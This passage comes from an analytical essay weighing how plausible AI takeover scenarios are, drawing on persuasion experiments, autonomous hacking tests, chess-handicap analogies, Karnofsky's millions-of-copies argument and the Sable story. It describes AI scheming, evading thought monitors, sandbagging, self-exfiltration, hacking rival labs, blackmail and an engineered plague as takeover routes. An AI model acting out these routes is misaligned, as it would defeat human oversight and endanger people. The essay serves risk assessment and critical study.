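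In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

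In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

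A misaligned AI might prefer to influence people without their noticing, perhaps by working small arguments into everyday conversations for weeks. These experiments can't show whether that would succeed, because each persuader argued for an assigned position in one short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. A misaligned AI could also argue openly for a policy that suited it while hiding its reasons, which is closer to what the experiments measured.

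### From an opinion to power

Changing votes would bring an AI closer to political power than changing opinions on a policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a six-minute chat moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 participants that AI models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements.

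AI persuasion can only work if people pay attention to the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments on AI persuasion make participants sit through it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A campaign starting from nothing would struggle to get millions of voters to spend 14 minutes arguing about housing policy.

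A popular chatbot has much less trouble getting attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to one every week. If one of these systems argued for the same candidate in all its conversations, even a 2-point effect could decide a close election. But the candidate would take office, so the AI would still need some hold over the winner. It would also have to keep its developer, journalists and the losing side from noticing what it was telling people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defenders will have AI too, and in an election those defenders could include rival campaigns.

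Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if every side has equally good AI, the companies that build it could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. This is plausible for a company, but a misaligned AI would have to control those choices itself to gain the same influence.

It might be easier for an AI to make people hesitate to resist it than to turn them into devoted followers. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but had no detectable effect when the AI tried to make them more confident. However, hesitating about a housing policy in a survey is very different from hesitating during an AI takeover.

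Persuading the guard is a different problem, because the AI needs one person to do something extreme, and an average shift in opinion doesn't show how often that would happen. An AI could improve its chances by approaching many people. If, for illustration, one guard in 1,000 would give way, an AI that approached 1,000 guards would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. But if one in 100 would report the attempt, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than one in 10,000. The AI can avoid being reported by making its request look harmless, as it does with the person mixing vials in the protein story, but a guard knows what the AI is asking.

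In these experiments, neither the persuaders nor the AI could use some obvious ways of influencing participants, such as paying them, threatening them or reading their private messages. An AI with money could hire people, and an AI that had broken into their email might know whom to blackmail. An AI's ability to influence people could therefore depend heavily on its ability to hack.

### What the hardest hacking test found

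AI hacking improved quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

The institute then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

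The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised the Zero Energy network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests.

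Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The missing safeguards matter a great deal for criminal use of the public version, but less for a takeover story, which assumes that the AI wants to break in and depends on whether it can. The head start is more relevant, because it makes the test weaker evidence about whether an AI can get into a network from outside. The AI Security Institute had explained that attacks on its simulated networks begin with the attacker already having some access.

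The lack of defenders seems to me the biggest limitation. Fifteen hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice an intruder and start cutting off its access. An AI in a real attack would have to work quietly or very fast, and this test didn't measure whether it could do either.

Some real products have also proved harder to hack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6.2 Astra has since followed, so these figures may already understate what the best models can do.

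Outside the laboratory, attackers have already benefited from AI. An NCSC official argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, although attacks had not yet risen much. By late November, the agency was reporting "a marked rise" in attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were people using AI tools, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation.

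### After the break-in

A low price makes it possible to attack many targets at once. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks as exposed as Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Attacks on real networks would often cost more, and the first few victims might warn the rest. Still, an AI could get into many organisations even if most of its attacks failed.

What an AI could do by hacking an organisation depends on the organisation. It might steal money, but it would have to spend it before a bank froze the account. It might run copies of itself on captured computers, but a large model needs powerful hardware, and the hardware's owners would probably notice the loss. Damaging equipment is easier than running it, as Stuxnet suggests. An AI that seized a power station would still need staff to repair the station and deliver fuel, unless it already had robots that could do the work.

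The owners would also fight back, and could disconnect machines, restore backups and ask the police or the army for help. An AI might slow them down by hiding well, by spreading faster than they could clean up, or by making them afraid to switch off something they depended on. A story can reasonably include any of this, but neither the institute's test nor the persuasion experiments measured it.

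AIs have shown that they can win over a stranger in a short text conversation and take over an unmonitored company network within a day, so scenario writers don't have to ask readers to take these abilities on faith. Writers are still extrapolating when their AI wins over a determined guard, keeps a whole population persuaded, or holds thousands of networks against people trying to take them back.

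Takeover by hacking seems to require less extrapolation from current results than takeover by persuasion. Between April and November 2026, the best hacking result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to twelve in twelve on a strong one. An obvious next test is to add human defenders. In persuasion, the AI's measured advantage came largely from giving people more to read. A more intelligent model might not gain much more that way, because people can only read so much in 14 minutes.

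## If the named mechanism fails, how much should the worry shrink?

Suppose titotal is right and diamondoid bacteria will never work. Many people who fear AI would say this changes very little, because they never claimed to know which method a superintelligence would use.

Before discussing nanotechnology in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims more generally that a powerful enough mind with even a modest way of influencing the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. Nanotechnology is his usual example, and he treats it as a lower bound because he expects a much smarter AI to find a method at least as good.

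This argument depends on the named method working. If the method fails, people can still believe the general claim, but they need another reason for it, and they usually take one from chess.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves, and asked what it then meant to believe that Kasparov was brilliant. If he tried to guess the next move of Kasparov or of a lesser grandmaster, he would give the same answer for both, the best move he could find himself. But his belief in Kasparov's brilliance does affect his forecast of the result, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win.

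Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use a newer example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody could predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 without playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. A footnote explains that the rules of chess determine everything that can follow from a position, but no player can see all of it. A stronger player sees more, so a novice surprised by one of Stockfish's moves should conclude that they have missed something in the position.

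On this view, showing that one takeover method fails is like showing a novice that Stockfish can't win with one particular sacrifice. The novice should still expect to lose. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, went further and saw little point in discussing the details of such a fight.

The argument is sound for chess because the novice is relying on a huge number of earlier games that Stockfish played under the same rules. Superintelligence has no such record against humanity. In chess, both players also have the same kinds of move, and the loser can't shut the winner down.

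How much extra intelligence helps also depends on the type of game. In an online discussion of the analogy, one commenter noted that anyone can learn to draw at noughts and crosses against even the cleverest opponent, because the game is so small. The commenter thought the real world was at the other extreme, with so many possible actions that humans play it like a four-year-old on their third game of chess. Another commenter thought uncertainty could cancel much of the advantage of intelligence. A far more intelligent forecaster would hardly do better than anyone else at predicting the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors grow. In a world like that, only plans with a wide margin for error are practical, and a wide margin usually takes resources.

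### How large a handicap can skill overcome?

An AI would probably start with far fewer resources than humanity, so one amateur chess player tried playing Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces missing. Based on their ratings, the amateur had about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur lost only one game in ten, mostly because they avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without one rook, it won about 20 in a row before the amateur drew, and the amateur needed roughly 30 more games to win one.

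The amateur concluded that intelligence can't overcome a large enough disadvantage in resources. If people discovered a rogue AI early, its disadvantage could be enormous. For example, even a very intelligent AI would find it hard to stop a missile heading for its server farm.

But Stockfish was a poor choice for this experiment. It chooses moves by assuming perfect replies, so when it is far behind it passes up many attacks that a human might fail to stop. The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have made versions specifically for handicap games, training them against a network that imitates human players. These versions look for positions in which people make mistakes.

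In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played the chess program Leela for prize money. In 31 games that it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Its opponents had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on two home computers, one of which handled up to 12 games at once. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in much faster games against strong players, Leela has given up its queen for only a knight and still scored over 86% after 300 games.

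Some of the online results probably overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing play on, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Large handicaps can also still let a weak player win. The discussion of those data describes someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life and beat Leela after a few attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

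Time also helps the humans. From the rook games, Leela's team estimated that strong players performed about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz. In ordinary chess, a player rated 600 points higher than their opponent would be expected to score about 97%. A takeover that lasts months would give people much more time to think than one that ends in a second.

So skill can make up for a bigger handicap than the amateur's games suggested, at least when the stronger player knows how its opponents make mistakes. An AI would have plenty of information about human mistakes but no practice at taking over the world.

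An AI wouldn't need to be better than people at everything to take over. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish dominates human players even though it misunderstands some positions that they can judge correctly. One example is a fortress, where the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. But chess tests a fairly narrow skill, whereas a takeover might require chemistry, hacking and the ability to keep power stations running. A superintelligence has all these abilities by definition. The analogy is less helpful for an AI that attempts a takeover before reaching that level, because it might be far better than people at hacking and far worse at running a power station.

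The chess argument works if the stronger player doesn't start from a lost position. Nobody knows whether humanity's advantage in the real world is equivalent to a rook, a queen or much more. Stories like Yudkowsky's are meant to show that the AI's position is winnable, so a serious error in one of them should reduce the worry somewhat.

### The boilers and the sandbar

Commenters under titotal's nanotechnology post argued about how much the failure of a named mechanism should count. One said an AI wouldn't need diamond, because heavily engineered bacteria could kill everyone. Another objected to this switch with a story about a ship.

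Alice says ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but the commenter thought people should notice the switch and become at least somewhat less confident in her conclusion, especially if she had founded the group warning everyone about the ship.

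A defender of Yudkowsky answered that Alice's real theory was sabotage, and that she gave exploding boilers as one possible method because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The reply was that if Alice had always predicted a lone saboteur would sink the ship by blowing up the boilers, learning that a lone saboteur couldn't do it would still be evidence against her.

Another defender rewrote Yudkowsky's nanotechnology passage with the saboteur as MacGyver, a television hero who improvises his way out of trouble with whatever he can find. The defender imagined giving MacGyver a 56.4% chance of sinking the ship. Reading Bob's rather cautious assessment of the boilers would not change that estimate, because the boilers were only an illustration.

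The critics had two good replies. First, suppose everyone who fears MacGyver got together and proposed the ten most plausible ways he could sink the ship, and none of them would work. It would be strange not to worry less after that, so a single failure should presumably reduce the worry too, though by less. Second, people would have been less worried if nobody had ever been able to give an example of how MacGyver might do it. The defender asked how much a single failure should reduce the worry.

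### Putting a number on "some"

How much the worry should shrink depends on how much more often a favoured example fails when no fatal route exists than when one does. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Imagine 200 possible worlds. In 100 of them, an AI has some way to kill everyone, and in the other 100 it doesn't, so the starting probability is 50%. In every world, people who fear AI put forward their favourite example of such a way, and experts examine it. Suppose the example fails in 40 of the worlds where a way exists, because people picked the wrong one, and in 70 of the worlds where none exists. (In the other 30 worlds where none exists, the experts miss the flaw.) The example has failed in 110 worlds, and an AI has a way to kill everyone in 40 of those, so the failure lowers the probability from 50% to about 36%.

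Now suppose that people choose examples badly and experts judge them badly, so the example fails in 50 of the worlds with a fatal route and 55 of the worlds without one. A failure then lowers the probability of a fatal route only to 50 out of 105, or about 48%.

Both sides of the ship argument could accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how informative an example is. The MacGyver defender treats the boilers as almost uninformative. For 56.4% to fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the two failure rates would have to be something like 50% and 50.2%, which is hard to believe about an example that someone has recommended for years. The defender has a better case on the quality of the evidence, because titotal doubted diamondoid machines without showing that they were impossible, and doubt should change people's estimates less than a clear refutation would.

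Small changes can also add up. If each example had a 50% chance of failing if the worry is right and 55% if it is wrong, ten independent failures would lower the probability that it is right from 50% to about 28%. But people who start out nearly certain will move less. With the more informative rates of 40% and 70%, someone who began at 95% would still be at about 92% after one failure. This may partly explain why Yudkowsky's critics think he ignores evidence, although his high starting figure needs its own defence.

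How an example is presented also matters. Yudkowsky presented nanotechnology as an attainable lower bound, not just as an illustration. If he was wrong, readers have learned something about both the world and his judgement of what an AI could do.

Evidence about examples has to be able to move people in both directions. If AlphaFold 2's success made Yudkowsky's story more believable, bad news about a later step should make it less believable. Likewise, anyone reassured by the difficulties with diamond should worry more about hacking after the UK institute's 2026 results.

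### Does a list of alternatives help?

Defenders can also make a disjunctive argument, which needs only one of several routes to work. The closest thing to a list in *AGI Ruin* comes where Yudkowsky explains how capable an AI must be before a mistake with it could be fatal. It contains five examples:

- People authorise an AI to build a nanosystem, and it is smart enough to do so.
- An AI gets onto the internet without permission and pays someone to put together the ingredients for a nanosystem.
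- An AI gets onto the internet without permission and uses hacked computers to build something smarter than itself.
- An AI can treat people as machinery to manipulate, and has any two-way channel to them.
- An AI improves itself until it can arrange the nanosystem or the manipulation.

Yudkowsky's list contains fewer separate routes than it appears to. The first two need nanotechnology. If an AI builds a smarter one, the successor still needs a way to win, and self-improvement leads back to nanotechnology or manipulation. If nanotechnology is impossible, manipulation and whatever a smarter AI might think of remain. Yudkowsky ends the list with "etcetera", so he clearly didn't regard it as complete.

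Suppose an AI has three independent routes to takeover, each with a 30% chance of working. There is about a 66% chance that at least one works. Ruling one out lowers this to 51%, which is still high. But even routes that look different can fail for the same reason, so they may not be independent.

But perhaps all three depend on whether thinking can replace most laboratory experiments. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can, and that no route works otherwise. If each route has a 60% chance of working when thinking can replace the experiments, it still has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is now 47%, and ruling one out lowers it to 24%, because the failure also makes it less likely that thinking can replace the experiments.

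How much the worry should shrink depends largely on why the example failed. If diamond machines fail because their tiny parts stick together, that is no reason to doubt that an AI could hack a power company. If they fail because even a superintelligence would need years of experiments, engineered bacteria and most other new weapons become less likely too. This would barely affect hacking, since an AI can often test an attack on a copy of the software in minutes. A failure caused by the need for experiments should therefore make people who mainly feared a secret invention noticeably less worried, but it gives those who mainly feared hacking little reason to change their minds.

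### Can anything count against the claim?

If defenders can always suggest another route to takeover, critics may reasonably ask what would change the defenders' minds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are criticising what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about the motives of AIs, rather than the methods an AI might use to take over.

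Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with strange goals, and that these AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory like this should make testable predictions about the AIs that come before superintelligence. They call a theory that only makes predictions about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as the result of training an AI to seem friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do count blackmail, cheating and flattery by AIs as evidence for alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are very human.

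The complaint is only partly right when applied to takeover methods. Researchers can test many of the methods separately, as they have with placing atoms and hacking networks. They can't refute the claim that *some* method exists, because no list of failures can be complete, but they can make it less probable, as the example of ten failures shows. A defender who refuses to lower the probability after any failure is treating examples as worthless evidence, so they shouldn't use examples to persuade people either.

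*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, agrees that the arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but points out that they could still be true. It says much depends on people's starting probabilities and whether they give more weight to theory or evidence. It predicts that developers will solve alignment by improving the technology step by step, so it does not defend Yudkowsky's pessimism.

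Several readers objected when the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable, so people have to rely on logical arguments until then. This is a fair defence of using logic, but the conclusion still depends on its premises, and logic can't settle the size of humanity's advantage. Another reader wanted critics to answer the best version of the case for doom, which doesn't need AIs to have alien goals. A third replied that so large a change would make it a different argument from the one Yudkowsky and Soares had made.

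In a separate online debate, one participant suggested that the charge may apply equally to both sides. If two people expect AI to improve in the same way and disagree only about whether it eventually kills everyone, neither can prove the other wrong beforehand. On this view, the pessimists have made plenty of successful predictions compared with people who thought human-level AI was centuries away. But a critic argued that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should offer more, just as someone who says an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to tell astronomers where to look.

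Yudkowsky answers, as in the chess argument, that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points along the way. This would be more convincing if the endpoint had the kind of support that a prediction about Stockfish has. Before a game starts, Stockfish's rating summarises a long series of successful predictions.

Some of the missing evidence could come from AIs that are dangerous but not yet strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period with such AIs, and compare them to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. Yudkowsky stresses that people must succeed on the "first critical try" because they won't survive a failure, but he also writes that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer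 of training AI with human feedback, complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the line between having only one critical try and being unable to learn anything before it. Failed takeover attempts should give people evidence about which methods work if AI improves gradually, but there may be none to study if it improves very suddenly.

Secrecy is another obstacle to testing. Under titotal's post, one commenter refused to say which engineered bacteria would be dangerous, because the information might help someone make them. Another joked that they knew how to stop any such bacteria but couldn't reveal that either. A more practical suggestion was to show the details privately to a qualified sceptic whom both sides trusted. The sceptic could then announce how many of the proposed methods looked workable without describing them.

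## What do stories without exotic technology put in its place?

Some writers answered the critics with takeover stories that don't start with nanotechnology. The AI in these stories needs another way to win and another way to keep running afterwards.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, replaced exotic technology with a great many copies of an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He thought these AIs could defeat humanity even if they never became much cleverer than people.

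Developing an AI, known as training, takes far more computing than running one copy. Karnofsky based his figures for both on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. His calculation goes like this:

1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
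4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million.

If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 300 million copies of the AI at once for another year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies don't sleep, so each could work about four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week.

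The number of copies depends only on how much more computing it takes to train the AI than to run it. Karnofsky assumes that running it takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and substituting her estimate for that figure alone would leave about 32 million copies. But he says that using all of her central assumptions would give more copies than his figures do. The workforce could also grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power.

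People could still switch the computers off, so the copies need somewhere safe, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". The AIs might use threats, tricks or promises to recruit people to rent servers and buy land in their own names. They might make a company's server farm appear to be doing its normal work. If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government. The AIs would then build factories and weapons at the headquarters until people hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

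Karnofsky assumes the most important part, that the AIs would work together against humanity. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building such AIs "for some weird reason", because he wants to discuss whether the AIs would win before asking why they would fight. He answers the objection that other AIs would protect people in the same way, by supposing that those AIs would also turn against humanity. He says little about how the copies would agree on a plan, beyond remarking in a footnote that they could email one another. If one copy in a million gave the plan away, about 300 copies would do so. Copies of the same model might find it easier to agree than people do, since they would start with the same goals, but a test that caught one of them might also catch the rest.

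### Beating governments instead of individuals

A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the AI ordinary weapons, such as drones, computer viruses and engineered diseases. Its author was replying to Aaronson, Shermer and Smith, who had complained that year about the missing mechanism. The author thought nanotechnology was probably the wrong answer to them because ordinary weapons would be enough. The story is modeled on Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, rather than on Skynet, the computer that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

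On this view, an AI only has to defeat the governments, armies and other institutions that organise the world's eight billion people, who could then put up hardly any resistance as individuals. The Spanish conquered the Aztecs with guns, steel, disease and a series of ordinary battles and sieges, which were enough to upset a delicate balance of power. Humans have wiped out about 80% of chimpanzees in a century, mostly by destroying their habitat, poaching and spreading disease, even though killing them is illegal.

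The plot begins in an AI company that lets an AI adviser allocate its resources. The adviser regularly produces advances, and the company keeps the adviser secret to stay ahead. The adviser also hacks into rival labs and installs copies of itself there, so AIs that seem to be competing are really on the same side. Any lab that gets nervous and shuts its adviser down falls behind.

The AI then persuades one lab to build robots and drones, which are profitable and popular. Perhaps it also starts a war, so that every country has to automate or lose. Within a few years, robots run the economies and armies of the United States, China and Russia. The people in charge see only what the AI puts on their screens, much as Stuxnet fed false readings to Iranian technicians. Killing everyone is then comparatively easy, and the author suggests the AI could use a virus, military drones or robot butlers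 with knives.

Every weapon in this story is familiar, but the author assumes a vastly superhuman AI strategist from the start. The AI's most impressive feat is to hack all the leading labs and keep the hacks secret for years. Stuxnet is a mixed precedent for that, because it fooled the technicians, but outside security researchers found it in 2010 and worked out what it was for.

The author is more convincing about why people would go along with the plan. Each company or country gains by handing over a little more control, and loses if it alone refuses. The story therefore works without a sudden improvement in the AI, and the author says it could take 20 years. It assumes that people will keep competing when they ought to co-operate, which is easier to believe than a week-long nanotechnology project.

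### Sable and the plague

Yudkowsky later co-wrote a story in which the AI gains control before it has nanotechnology. The story takes up three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes the plot in detail.

A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and leaves it running overnight on 200,000 GPUs to work on hard math problems. Sable thinks in strings of numbers instead of words. During the night, its thinking changes so much that the alarms meant to catch thoughts of escape no longer go off. Galvanic will soon train Sable further on whatever thinking solved the problems, so Sable mixes in thoughts it wants its future copies to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because that would attract attention.

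Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies begin to work together. They steal the file that contains Sable and run it on 2,000 GPUs obtained by theft, fraud, blackmail or diverting other people's computers. They also replace Galvanic's next public model with a version of their own. Over the following months they befriend lonely people, run scams, take remote jobs using fake video and sabotage rival AI projects. But some military labs are out of reach, and Sable wants to weaken humanity without losing the technology it still depends on.

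Sable's solution is a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes 12 types of cancer about a month later. Patients need personalised cures, and people use every GPU in the world to run Sable's public version, which designs them. This lets Sable choose whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots replace the dead workers. Three years after leaving the lab, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence, develops its first molecular factories in about a week, and eventually boils the oceans to cool its power plants.

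Nanotechnology therefore now comes at the end of the story instead of the beginning. The plague gives Sable control, and robots do the work. But the plague seems closer to exotic technology than a drone or a stolen password is. Rous sarcoma virus can give chickens tumours within weeks, but human papillomavirus usually takes many years to cause cancer, and nobody has shown how to make a virus that spreads like a cold and quickly causes a dozen human cancers.

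On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*). They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself and gone straight to the superintelligence, which they consider entirely plausible but thought would feel less plausible in a story. They say they picked the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. The technology in the ending is their best guess at what physics allows (*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*).

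They predict only humanity's defeat, just as they would bet on the chess engine Stockfish without knowing its moves. Showing that the plague is unlikely therefore doesn't refute their prediction. But a reader who finds the plague convincing has no extra reason to believe in the faster takeover they left out.

AI in Context's 40-minute video about the book changed Sable to resemble current AIs more closely. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies, while the book's Sable is a single mind that gets better as it uses more machines. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous AI might not need a major breakthrough in design. This change removes one assumption but makes another harder to accept, because people can read an AI's thoughts more easily when it thinks in words.

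### What reviewers disliked about Sable

Kraus's review for the legal and security site Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), made the most detailed complaints about the plot. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing on the finished Sable, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly. The world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic for the world of 2025, and even less plausible for a world with AIs as capable as Sable.

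Events in 2026 mostly support Kraus. The AI Security Institute was testing leading models for hacking ability, and OpenAI had publicly admitted that its AI had escaped human control and hacked another company. An investigator looking into a strange cyberattack would now have good reason to suspect an AI. Still, government tests might not catch an AI that hides its abilities, as Sable does. Galvanic is also fairly careful in some ways in the book. It uses half a dozen tricks to prevent an escape, all of which worked on earlier models.

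Kraus also pointed out that every obstacle Sable gets past is a chance for people to stop it. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AIs could watch the smarter ones for signs of plotting. If Sable had a 90% chance of getting past each of ten independent obstacles, and any failure ended the plot, it would succeed only about 35% of the time. The book partly answers this by giving Sable several ways to steal its own file and several ways into biology laboratories, though a failed attempt might alert people to the next one.

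In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier found parts of the story plausible, though she noticed that the diamond-strength machines were still there. She objected to how Sable gets so far ahead of everyone else. She thought the story depended on AI going very quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book hardly defended this. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on such a jump.

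In the story, Sable has nearly taken over by the time it makes itself superintelligent, so the final jump matters less than Collier suggests. Her objection is stronger against the beginning, when Sable becomes a master schemer in one night and no other AI is good enough to catch it. Collier says that most people working on AI safety are much less convinced that a single AI will suddenly become so powerful, and that even supporters of *AI 2027*, a well-known takeover scenario, expect several competing AIs.

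In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer readily accepted that an AI like Sable could win. The reviewer, a parent, compared human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid. The reviewer objected to what the book assumed about the AI itself. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that people can't build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own, and had made a weak case that a lab might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

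Other complaints were about the writing. In his *Spectator* review, *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) called the book a blend that included "third-rate sci-fi" and compared its parables to a school play about road safety. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thought style was a bigger problem than content and cited a tortuous sentence about Sable. These remarks don't count against the plot, since bad writing doesn't make a takeover less likely. But both reviewers also found gaps in the reasoning. Ball thought the book skipped over how anyone would build such an AI and why safeguards would inevitably fail. The Transformer reviewer wanted a better explanation of why an AI with strange goals would necessarily exterminate people.

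None of these reviewers questioned the biology of the plague, although it may be the hardest thing Sable does before it becomes a superintelligence.

### Who runs the power stations?

An AI that kills people, or goes to war with them, may destroy the workforce it needs to repair power lines, mine metals and run chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI will no longer depend on human workers. Cotra, whose report Karnofsky used for his arithmetic, defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI that could keep itself going and increase its numbers if every human died.

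Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to exist within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee points to small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company behind them had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not widespread. Human-shaped robots need much better hands and have to be cheap and easy to repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week has to keep going back to the factory. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and that AI may improve that intelligence quickly.

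Chip factories pose a special problem because their workers know many things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if these workers all vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AIs on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error. Both answers are reasonable, but training and trial and error take time, and the training needs the workers' help.

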